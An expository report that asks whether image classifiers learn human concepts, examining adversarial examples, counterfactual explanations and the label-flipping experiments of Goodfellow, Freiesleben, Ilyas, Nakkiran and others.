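# Label-flipping images as a test of whether image classifiers have learned human concepts

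## What does it mean for a classifier to have learned a human concept?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers learn their labels from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes of animals, objects and scenes. Researchers usually grade a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of new photographs it labels correctly, and classifiers score very well. But they also make mistakes that look absurd to people, which raises the question of whether a classifier that labels pandas correctly has learned what people mean by "panda" or gets the label right some other way.

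Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known example of such a failure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that both people and GoogLeNet, a neural network trained on ImageNet, label "panda", and moved the pixel values up or down by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labeled the image "gibbon", though people still see a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from such results that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on ordinary photographs but fail on other inputs. Whether their conclusion follows depends on what it takes to learn a concept.

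### From pixels to labels

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, becomes 150,528 numbers. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives a short primer on the networks that process these lists. The networks consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't specify which properties of a panda the network should use to recognise it.

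We can think of every possible image as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into labeled regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. Altering an image moves its point, and the label flips when the point crosses a boundary.

A counterfactual image is an altered version of an image, kept close to it, that the model assigns to a different class. The class the image had before is the original class, and the class that the alteration aims for is the target class. To find such an image, a program typically looks for the x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

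d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

Here x is the original image, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered image x′, and y is the target class. The first term penalises distance from the original, the second penalises outputs far from the target class, and λ sets the balance between them.

The same search produces adversarial examples, and some researchers have treated these as identical to counterfactual images. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows why they differ by imagining a classifier that is always right. If we search for the closest image to a handwritten 3 that this classifier labels "9", we get a picture that really is a 9. The perfect classifier has counterfactual images but no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must also be misclassified. An adversarial example, such as the altered panda,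 is a counterfactual image that keeps its original human label (the class most people give an image when asked), so the model's new label is wrong. A small change that flips a model's label is therefore not evidence against the model until someone checks what people see in the altered picture.

### What a concept does

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Freiesleben leaves that question open and describes two roles that concepts play. In its abstractional role, a concept sorts things. For example, the Munich and London systems both count as metros, and a person who has learned the concept can tell fairly competently whether something is a metro. In its functional role, a concept makes other tasks possible. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it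 and can communicate effectively about it.

A person or a classifier can learn a concept partially. A child may add positive numbers correctly but make mistakes when one of them is negative. Similarly, a classifier may distinguish pandas from other animals well in clear photographs but badly in drawings. Whether such a model has learned the concept has no yes-or-no answer, so it is more useful to ask on which images and tasks it behaves as people do.

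Test accuracy measures something much narrower than whether a classifier has learned a human concept. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat a test score as a measurement and ask which conclusions it supports. If the test images are numerous, independent of the model and drawn from one fixed distribution, the score estimates how often the model will err on further images from that distribution. Any broader conclusion needs additional assumptions, each with its own evidence. For example, a score on photographs from the web gives no guarantee about a panda photograph with a computed pattern added, because the altered image does not come from the same distribution. The score also covers only one task, so it does not test the functional role.

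Even as a test of sorting images, the usual benchmark, ImageNet, is easier to pass without learning the concepts than its size suggests. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found that 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, so a model could get 68% on that class by recognising one building. The validation images for "canoe" contain only kayaks, so a model scores points on that class by calling kayaks canoes.

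*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that trained models exploit such dataset quirks. Of the 10,000 ImageNet pictures it studied, 2,156 contained objects from more than one class, and in 650 of those most annotators chose something other than the official label as the main object. Models still gave the official label far more often than they would by picking at random among the objects. For example, a "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often appears in the pictures with a more prominent military uniform. A model can learn that this combination tends to carry the helmet's label, but that pattern comes from how the dataset was assembled and has little to do with helmets.

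Evidence on the functional role is more favourable to the models. Engineers routinely take a network trained on one task, adapt it to a related one and get excellent results with little new data. Freiesleben argues that this could not work if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to its first dataset. The argument is sound but limited, because a feature can be general and reliable without being one that people use.

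### Four kinds of feature

Freiesleben describes four strategies that an imaginary network might use to tell sweaters from shoes. It might use the shape of the object, which defines the class. It might use cues that people also use, such as shoelaces or the pleats of a sweater, although a shoe without laces is still a shoe. It might use the fine texture typical of sweaters, which predicts the class very well both in the dataset and outside it. People do not use this texture, probably because other features predict even better and are easier to recognise from a distance. Finally, the network might use spurious features, such as a colour or background that happens to accompany sweaters in this dataset. A network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them does the same. Snow is a shortcut feature, which means that it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what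 people mean by the class.

All of these strategies can produce the same label for an ordinary photograph, so researchers cannot distinguish them by accuracy alone. They can do so by changing one feature of the photograph and leaving the others unchanged.

The distinction also makes the panda example harder to interpret. Freiesleben allows that the classifier may treat some texture in the altered picture as very gibbon-like, but he argues that the animal's shape, which differs plainly between pandas and gibbons, should have outweighed it. On this reading, the network could well have learned features for a panda's shape but given them too little weight. The flipped label alone does not show whether this happened or the network never learned those features. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use.

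### Four outcomes of altering an image

Let f(x) be the model's label for an image x, and h(x) the human label. Suppose the two labels match, and we alter x to get x′. Each label either changes or stays the same, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Human label | Model's label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | An edit turns a handwritten 3 into a 9, and the model's label becomes "9" |
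| Only the model changes | h(x′) = h(x) | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | People still see a panda; the model's label becomes "gibbon" |
| Only people change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | f(x′) = f(x) | An edit turns a 3 into a 5; the model's label stays "3" |
| Neither changes | h(x′) = h(x) | f(x′) = f(x) | Faint random noise leaves both labels at "panda" |

If a model shares the human category exactly, then f(x) = h(x) for every picture that people can label. An edit then changes the model's label if and only if it changes the human label, so only the first and last outcomes can occur. In the first outcome, the two new labels must also match. If an edit turns a 3 into an 8 for people but into a 9 for the model, both labels have changed but the model is wrong.

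One picture in either of the middle rows is enough to refute an exact match. It does not show how much the two categories differ, particularly because the programs that make these pictures deliberately search for failures. The first and last outcomes also do not prove that the model and people use the same features. If an edit turns a husky into a wolf and also adds snow, a model that relies on the snow will change its label just as people do.

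Most research has concentrated on the second row. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) treat both middle rows as adversarial examples. They call the panda type a sensitivity adversarial example, because the model reacts to a change that makes no difference to people. They call it an invariance adversarial example when people change their answer and the model does not. (In this report, only the panda type counts as an adversarial example.) The 3 in the table comes from their paper. Changing 20 pixels made it a 5 to people, but overly invariant models still labelled it "3".

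### Why the human label needs care

The change to the panda image is too small to see, so no survey is needed to know that people would still call it a panda. For larger changes, Tramèr and colleagues show that the human label h(x′) cannot be inferred from the size of the change alone. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then made a second version by adding random noise to the original, with the same total change in pixel values. The two pictures are equally far from the original by this measure, but only the noisy one still shows a goldfinch. The researchers also prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with people is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because such a measure could be used to label any picture by its nearest labelled neighbour.

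Researchers have to ask people for the labels, and people disagree even about handwritten digits. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 annotators, about six per image, answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. In their sample from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, 39.6% of the images did not get a unanimous answer. Most of this disagreement was mild, since the majority answer differed from the official label for only about 3% of the images. Disagreement was greater in a second set, which a generative model had made by blending two digits into one. There, 80.5% lacked unanimity, and the majority answer differed from the original label for about a third. An alteration that stops partway between two classes can produce a similar image, so human labels are likely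 to be least stable where label-flipping tests most depend on them. To deal with this, Tramèr and colleagues counted a human label as changed only if more than 70% of raters agreed on the new one.

Some disagreement between classifiers and people comes from the list of classes. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", words that people now use interchangeably. If a small change to an image flips a model's label from one to the other, the model hasn't missed a distinction that people make.

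People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Someone who would answer "panda" when asked what an image shows may still say yes when asked whether it contains something else. ImageNet's makers showed annotators one proposed label at a time and asked whether the picture contained that object. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated this procedure with other plausible labels, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images. When asked to pick the main object from several candidates, annotators chose far fewer labels, and their choice matched ImageNet's on only about 80% of images.

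A further problem with forcing people to choose is that they will do so even when they recognise nothing. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects such as "bagel". People were asked which of two labels the network had given, and they picked the correct one over a random alternative 74% of the time. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, took ten of the same patterns and offered four options. Agreement with the network was 49.8% when the alternatives were random, but fell to 28.5% when they shared some visible feature of the pattern. Guessing would give 25%. For example, the alternatives for a pattern with a glowing orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano", were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People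 had mostly been matching colours and curves to the least unsuitable word, rather than recognising the object.

Some pictures have no human label, so h(x) needs a value for "none of these". Tramèr and colleagues define a "garbage class" for inputs that people cannot label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, gave raters a "cannot tell" button. He altered small photographs from ten classes until they looked like coloured noise, while the model still gave the original label with nearly full confidence. People named the right class 88% of the time under mild alteration. Under the heaviest alteration, they named it about 8% of the time and pressed the button on roughly four trials in five. Only five people took part, so the figures are rough, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. Without the button, raters would have had to guess one of the ten classes, and their guesses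 would have looked as if they had seen some other object.

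## Why can a label flip without the picture seeming to change?

A classifier chooses a label by combining small contributions from a very large number of pixels. If every pixel changes by an amount too faint to see, in the direction that favours the target class, the combined effect can be enough to change the label. It is harder to explain why the search that finds these changes in photographs also produces sensible advice on a loan application.

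### One search with two uses

In its strict form, the search looks for the altered input x′ that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y

The problem usually can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so programs minimise the weighted sum given earlier, increasing the weight on reaching the target class y until the label changes.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this search as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect, by telling them which facts would have led to a different result. The idea comes from philosophy. On David Lewis's account, "if S had happened, Q would have happened" is true when Q holds in the possible world most like ours among those where S happens. The distance d stands in for this resemblance. Freiesleben notes that Lewis admitted that similarity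 between worlds was the weak spot of his theory, and the search has the same weakness.

Security researchers were already using the same search to make classifiers fail. Wachter and colleagues called the result, an adversarial perturbation, "a counterfactual by a different name".

### Fifty thousand small changes

A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A linear classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score. In this example, a score below zero means "panda" and a score above zero means "gibbon", every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a panda scores −1.5.

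The smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit file is 1/255. We raise every pixel that has a positive weight by one step and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by one step (ignoring the few that are already fully white or black). Each change adds 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, to the score. Together, the changes to all 50,176 pixels add about 1.97. The score rises to +0.47 and the label becomes "gibbon".

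The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is 224/255, or about 0.88. If we instead move each pixel in a 10 by 10 block by 0.5 in its helpful direction, the Euclidean distance is 5, and anyone would notice the change because it is half the range from black to white. But the score shifts by only 100 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, so the label stays "panda". The table adds two more cases and the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

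| Change to the picture | Shift in score | New score | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 1/255, helpful direction | 1.97 | +0.47 | 0.88 | 197 |
| Every pixel by 1/255, random direction | about ±0.01 | about −1.5 | 0.88 | 197 |
| 100-pixel block by 0.5, helpful direction | 0.50 | −1.00 | 5 | 50 |
| 400-pixel block by 0.5, helpful direction | 2.00 | +0.50 | 10 | 200 |

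Random noise of the same faintness barely changes the score, because its pushes up and down nearly cancel. The computed pattern shifts the score about 224 times as far as typical random noise does, so a classifier can keep its label under ordinary camera noise but change it under a computed pattern that looks just like that noise. Cancellation also weakens visible edits. If half the weights in the block are negative, painting the whole block white shifts the score even less than the modest amount in the table.

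For a linear score, the nearest flip in Euclidean distance changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. All the weights here have the same size, so the nearest flip is the uniform pattern, scaled down to about three quarters of a file step per pixel, at a distance of 0.67. A search that minimises Euclidean distance will therefore return faint noise over the whole picture, because any visible edit that flips the label is much farther away.

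The shift in the score depends heavily on the number of pixels. With the same weights on a 28 by 28 picture, the usual size for handwritten digits, changing each pixel by one file step would shift the score by only 0.03.

### What carries over to deep networks

For small changes to a given picture, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model. The weights of that model are the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called DeepFool that treats the network as linear, takes the shortest step that would then reach the boundary, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats until the label changes.

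The approximation is much less reliable for large changes. The gradient changes as the picture does, so we can't use it to predict the effect of a visible block of altered pixels. In a deep network, such a block might activate previously inactive units and move the score much further than the linear sum suggests. The second half of the comparison in the table therefore applies to the linear example, and we would have to measure it separately for each network.

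The arithmetic also doesn't show that trained networks give typical pictures scores so close to the boundary. If panda photographs typically scored −50 in the linear example, changing every pixel by one file step would not change the label. A flip would take about 25 steps per pixel, a tenth of the range from black to white, which people would see. A large number of pixels produces invisible flips only if typical scores are close to the boundary relative to the combined strength of the weights.

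Researchers disagree about how much of the effect in real networks comes from linearity, and Freiesleben summarises the main positions. Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples in deep networks, proposed that they lie in regions of very low probability that training and test images miss. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this explanation and attributed adversarial examples to the networks' linear behaviour. Tanay and Griffin replied that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that adversarial examples arise because the boundary between classes is tilted and lies very close to the real images. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the faint patterns are useful features that people don't use. The linear example shows that faint changes can add up, but it doesn't explain why training would produce weights that let them, so it doesn't decide between these views.

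### Loan advice and image noise

*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) contrasts a loan decision with an image classification. A bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000. A search for what would change the decision finds that the model would have approved the loan at £45,000, which is useful for the applicant to know. When the same computation runs on a photograph, it produces noise, from which a person learns nothing about why the model classified the image as a panda. Browne and Swift call this gap the "explanatory divide".

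Wachter and colleagues had offered two reasons for it. The first is that attacks on image classifiers measure distance in the wrong way: most of them favour small changes to many variables, whereas people want an explanation that names only a few. They recommended a weighted Manhattan distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the data. A change to a feature that varies a lot is therefore penalized less.

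They showed the effect of the choice of distance measure with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance and race restricted to its two permitted values, the search produced grade-point averages of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the weighted Manhattan distance, it left every student's grades unchanged and changed the exam scores to between 32 and 36. It also changed race to white for the two Black students, which revealed a bias in the model. In this case, the distance measure determined whether the output made sense.

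On the linear image, the same remedy achieves much less. Moving the score by one unit takes 100 units of plain Manhattan distance wherever the change falls, so a visible block does as well as faint noise. Any set of helpful changes that adds up to 150 takes the panda to the boundary, and all such sets tie for nearest. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that an explanation in terms of closest worlds has to cover every tied input. Here the full explanation would be that helpful changes must total 150, which is true of the model but gives no information about pandas.

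Weighting by MADₖ breaks the tie by making the search start with the pixels whose brightness varies most across the dataset, changing each as much as possible before moving to the next. This doesn't help, because the result would be specks wherever photographs vary most. If the search instead minimised the number of altered pixels, it would need to alter at least 150, and the measure would not make them form a shape.

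Browne and Swift make the same point with evidence from real networks. They cite experiments by Su and colleagues, who could make a network misclassify most images by changing one pixel in each. A person can see the altered pixel, and no change could be sparser, but it doesn't explain why the picture should count as something else. (The evenly weighted linear model can't reproduce this result, since one pixel moves its score by at most 0.01. Networks that misclassify an image after a one-pixel change must be far more sensitive to some pixels than to others, or have scores very near the boundary.) So sparse changes, though easier to report, aren't necessarily easier to understand. This is evidence against the distances researchers had tried, but it leaves open whether another distance would work.

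Wachter and colleagues gave a second reason: adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. An explanation should describe a possible world, and on this view the altered panda image does not. They called the idea informal and wrote that counterfactuals would need further research before anyone could rely on them for natural images.

Browne and Swift object that manipulated images are too common to be called impossible. They also cite studies in which people printed adversarial images and photographed the prints with poor cameras, and the classifier still failed. This is a good reply to the claim that such images could never reach a camera. It works less well against the narrower claim that they are unlike the photographs on which the model trained, since a photograph of a printed attack is still very unusual. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual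 Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, cite several studies that found adversarial examples among images that do look like ordinary data, including some that image generators produced. So adversarial examples may often be unlike real photographs, but that can't be what defines them.

### Do single pixels mean too little?

Browne and Swift argue that pixel values lack the meaning of inputs such as income and exam scores. People already reason about income and exam scores, but nobody would accept the redness of one pixel as the reason a picture shows a building. The mathematics is the same for pixel values and meaningful facts, so no change to the search can fix this. Browne and Swift conclude that an explanation of an image classifier would have to use meaningful quantities inside the network. In their invented example, the model would have labelled the picture "car" instead of "building"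 if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. Such explanations depend on finding these units, which they regard as an unsolved problem.

The linear example supports them up to a point. Its nearest flip is unreadable because the score depends a little on every input and on nothing that a person would name. But the explanation can fail even when every input has a plain meaning. If the 50,176 inputs were facts about a loan applicant, the Euclidean search would return a list of 50,176 tiny changes for her to make to her life, and she could do nothing with it.

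Pixels that mean nothing individually can also form a clear explanation together. Freiesleben reproduces handwritten digits in which the search changed a group of pixels at the lower left, and people can see at once that the model uses the stroke there to tell a six from a five. They recognize the pattern that the changed pixels form, so the useful question is why the search so rarely finds a pattern people can recognize in photographs.

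### Freiesleben's two differences

Freiesleben agrees that the difference between the two has to do with meaning, but he thinks Browne and Swift look for it in the wrong place. His counterexample is an applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is a meaningful input that anyone can understand, but changing it is still an attack on the model. The model's new answer is a mistake because nothing relevant to the loan has changed.

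He proposes two differences instead. The main one is that only an adversarial example has to be misclassified, as his perfect classifier showed. The second is that a counterfactual must be the nearest input with a different label, or tie for nearest, while an adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen distance ε.

The linear example shows why the first difference can't come from the search. Suppose the pictures are documents with an invisible watermark, and a document is genuine exactly when this weighted sum of its pixels is above zero. The same faint pattern would then turn a forgery into a genuine document, and the classifier would be right to change its label. The picture, the model, the distance and the output of the search are the same as in the panda case. The only difference is the true label, which the search doesn't use.

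The watermark example also distinguishes the two accounts, because the model's new answer is correct but a person still can't read the change. With the pets, a person can read the change, but the new answer is wrong. Browne and Swift explain what makes the output of a search useful to a reader, and Freiesleben explains what makes it an error. The two are easy to confuse because an invisible change to a photograph of a panda is both unreadable and produces a wrong answer. The error matters more for judging whether a classifier has learned a human concept, because a model could be right about every picture and still be hard to explain.

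Freiesleben insists on the nearest input because a more distant one may include changes that don't affect the model's output. In his example, an alternative application makes the same changes as the nearest one but also changes the applicant's gender. If the model ignores gender, a reader would wrongly take it for part of the reason. The same thing can happen in a linear model. If we brighten two pixels equally, one with weight +0.01 and the other with −0.01, the score stays the same. We could add thousands of such pairs to the changes that flip the label, enough to draw a visible shape, and a viewer would naturally assume that the shape had changed the label.

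Freiesleben separately explains why searches on photographs nearly always end in errors, which these definitions don't account for. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those from different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate and is unreliable. Models extrapolate better on tables of personal data, which have fewer variables and simpler relations between them. Researchers who work with such tables also tend to choose distances and constraints that keep the altered person realistic. In the linear example, this explanation would mean that ordinary photographs hardly vary along the faint pattern, so training would have done little to make the classifier ignore it. This is plausible, but it is inferred from what training usually does and has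 not been measured.

### When the two searches return the same thing

Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out how far the outputs of the two kinds of method differ. For a linear score with weights w, let m be the shift needed to reach the target score. The search of Wachter and colleagues, with squared Euclidean distance, then changes the input by

δ = m · w / (‖w‖² + λ)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is here the weight on distance. DeepFool changes it by m · w / ‖w‖² when the target is the boundary itself. An attack by Carlini and Wagner changes it by c · w, where c is a constant that the attacker chooses. All three move the input in exactly the same direction and differ only in how far they go.

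In the linear image, ‖w‖² is about 5.02 and m is 1.5. With λ = 1, the explanation method stops at a score of −0.25, a little short of the boundary. As λ shrinks towards zero, its output becomes identical to DeepFool's. Carlini and Wagner's attack gives the same picture when c is about 0.3, so nobody could tell from the altered picture alone which method had made it.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on data about income, bail and credit. On small neural networks for the income and bail data, they ranked the features by how much each method had changed them. The correlation between the ranking from Wachter and colleagues' method and those from the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97. But all of these experiments used Euclidean distance, which Wachter and colleagues had recommended against for their method. The agreement is strong evidence that the searches are the same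 when they use the same distance, but it doesn't test the claim that a better distance would separate them.

In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly. They kept Freiesleben's condition about the true label but dropped his requirement that a counterfactual be the nearest one, so by their definitions every adversarial example is also a counterfactual. Using four tables of personal data and three methods from each field, they measured how often each method's output changed the true label along with the model's. Real experts were not available to label new cases, so a simple program estimated the true label by majority vote among the five most similar people in a separate set of records, comparing them on a chosen subset of features.

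All three attacks were often better at changing the true label than Wachter and colleagues' explanation method, probably because that method stops as soon as it crosses the model's boundary, while attacks tend to go further. Changing the distance measure had only a small effect, and on the law school data the differences were not statistically significant. The choice of model often mattered more. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, the model's accuracy fell by 1.5% to 5%, and the searches produced more errors. Training against worst-case changes reduced the errors, most clearly on the law school data.

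These results fit Freiesleben's account well, because the difference depended on how closely the model followed the truth, not on which program ran the search. However, they come from tables with named features and a simulated expert, whereas photographs have far more inputs through which a faint pattern can affect the label.

*Counterfactual Training* (2026), which describes a way to train models on counterfactuals, uses the older definition of an adversarial example, a change too small to notice, rather than one based on the true label. The older definition is much more convenient, since a program can measure the size of a change but can't look up the true label of a picture nobody has seen. But it gives odd results near real borderlines. If a scrawled digit is almost exactly halfway between a 3 and a 9, a tiny change may properly turn one into the other, and a model that changes its answer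 to match has made no mistake.

### Could a better distance solve the problem?

Freiesleben doubted that a different measure of distance between pictures would solve the problem, but he left this as an empirical question. One option is to compare the activity that pictures cause in the later layers of a network, where units may respond to parts of objects. He notes that some of those units respond to several unrelated things, so distances between their activations may mean no more than distances between pixels. His more basic objection is that the altered panda looks almost identical to the original, so any measure that matched human judgement would put the two pictures very close together. A search for the nearest picture with a different label would then still find the altered panda well before a real gibbon.

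Zaher and colleagues think that the right measure of distance can solve this problem. They measure a change by its effect on the inner layers of a robust classifier, a network trained to keep its label under small worst-case changes to the pixels. Their method searches only pictures that an image generator can produce, starting from a real picture of the target class. It first finds a path from the original to that picture along which the robust classifier's activations change little and smoothly. It then pulls the far end of the path back towards the original as long as the model under study still assigns the target class. On three image datasets, they found that this worked better than earlier searches through a generator's internal code.

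The distance measure alone is unlikely to explain the success. Robust classifiers are designed to respond weakly to invisible changes, so a picture whose label flips after such a change should still count as very close to the original on this measure, as Freiesleben's objection predicts. The generator and the starting picture probably explain much of the success, because the generator makes many faint patterns hard to produce and the starting picture lets the search approach the boundary from among real members of the target class.

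## Does an invisible flip show that the model lacks the concept?

A flipped label on a picture that looks unchanged proves that the model's category and the human one differ somewhere. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded much more, namely that such a model hasn't learned the concept. Their conclusion needs an argument along these lines:

1. A small alteration changed the model's label, and people saw no change in the picture.
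2. So something that people don't use to recognise the object decided the model's label.
3. If a model has learned a concept, nothing of that kind decides its label.
4. So the model has not learned the concept.

Line 2 doesn't follow from the observation in line 1, because a model can use the same features of an animal as people do but detect them unreliably. Suppose a unit in the network responds to the black patches around a panda's eyes. It computes its response from pixel values, so a faint pattern might switch it off while the patches stay visible to people. The model would then mislabel the image because it failed to detect the patches, even though it used only features that people use.

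Line 3 is too strict, because a model can learn a concept partially, just as a person can. If "learned" means "matches the human category on every picture", line 3 is true, but then the conclusion is only that the match isn't perfect. Any stronger conclusion depends on what the faint pattern changes in the model, which could be a quirk of that one network or something that really helps to tell pandas from gibbons.

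### Training on mislabelled pictures

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a way to test this. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its value agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst alteration δ from some allowed set:

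useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

E stands for the average over pictures. Suppose a shape feature averages 0.8 in the right direction and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. Its average stays at or above 0.7, so the feature is robust. If a texture feature averages 0.2 and the attacker can shift it by 0.5, its average can fall to −0.3, which points to the wrong class. The texture feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it pushes a network to use both features.

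To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then took each training picture, chose a target class, and altered the picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class. They labelled the altered picture with the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole collection looks mislabelled. Finally, they trained a second classifier from scratch on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

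In one version of the experiment, they chose the target at random, so the visible object gave the new classifier no information about the label. In the other, they chose it by a fixed rule, such as the next class in the list, so the visible object perfectly predicted a wrong label. A classifier that learned from the visible object would then label every ordinary dog as another class. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

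| What the new classifier trained on | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifier was trained only on pictures that a person would call mislabelled, yet its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was far above the 10% expected from guessing. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned to rely on those quirks, which ordinary photographs don't contain. So at least some of the faint patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs, where they predict the class.

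The fixed-target version also closes most of the gap in line 2 for the flips it used. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition would count a badly measured human feature as useful and non-robust, since it mixes a real part with a fragile, uninformative part. But an attack on such a feature would flip only the uninformative part. The real part would still indicate a dog in an image labeled "cat", so the new classifier would learn the wrong association and fail the test. The classifier passed, so the fragile part must have been informative.

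The same idea explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks that learn from similar data tend to learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues built the fixed-target collection with a single network, then trained five network designs on it. The designs that learned most from the collection were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

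### Leaks, copied errors and plain bugs

Of several replies published within months, two raise doubts about how much the accuracies prove. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a classifier could still learn from visible features when the targets are random. Those features start with no relation to the new labels, so even a tiny push towards the target class creates a slight one. Goh trained a linear model on only ten simple features that provably survive small alterations. It reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test with random targets, well above chance, but 6.8% with fixed targets, below chance. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the figure for the reduced ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) The fixed-target accuracies, though lower, are therefore the better evidence.

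Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any pictures. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these errors reached 49.7%. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled photographs of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled photographs then classified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which a trained model's labels carry information about the model even when they are wrong.

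In Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team accepted the description but not the objection. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because frog pictures are often green. A new network can learn from this error that green suggests "frog", which is partly true. The team argues that distillation only works if the first model's features are useful, which was their original claim. I think they are right about usefulness, but people can see green grass. Wallace's result therefore shows that learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of features that people can't see. That evidence has to come from the fixed-target version, where visible features would have led the network to wrong answers.

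The most important reply is *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran searched for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others of the same design. Each step of the search moved the picture towards the target class for the first network and towards the correct class for the others. The resulting attacks fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks of the same size fooled the newly trained one 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with these attacks, the network trained on the altered pictures scored 2.5% on correctly labelled photographs, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks. So some adversarial examples carry no useful information and are errors of one network.

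Nakkiran also built a dataset in which the only thing to learn is whether a picture is all black or all white. The pictures have slight pixel noise, and one training label in ten is wrong. With brightness running from −1 to +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel, barely more than one step in an ordinary image file, then flipped its prediction on nearly every test picture. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the training data. It had learned the right boundary by then, and further training distorted that boundary to fit the mislabelled pictures.

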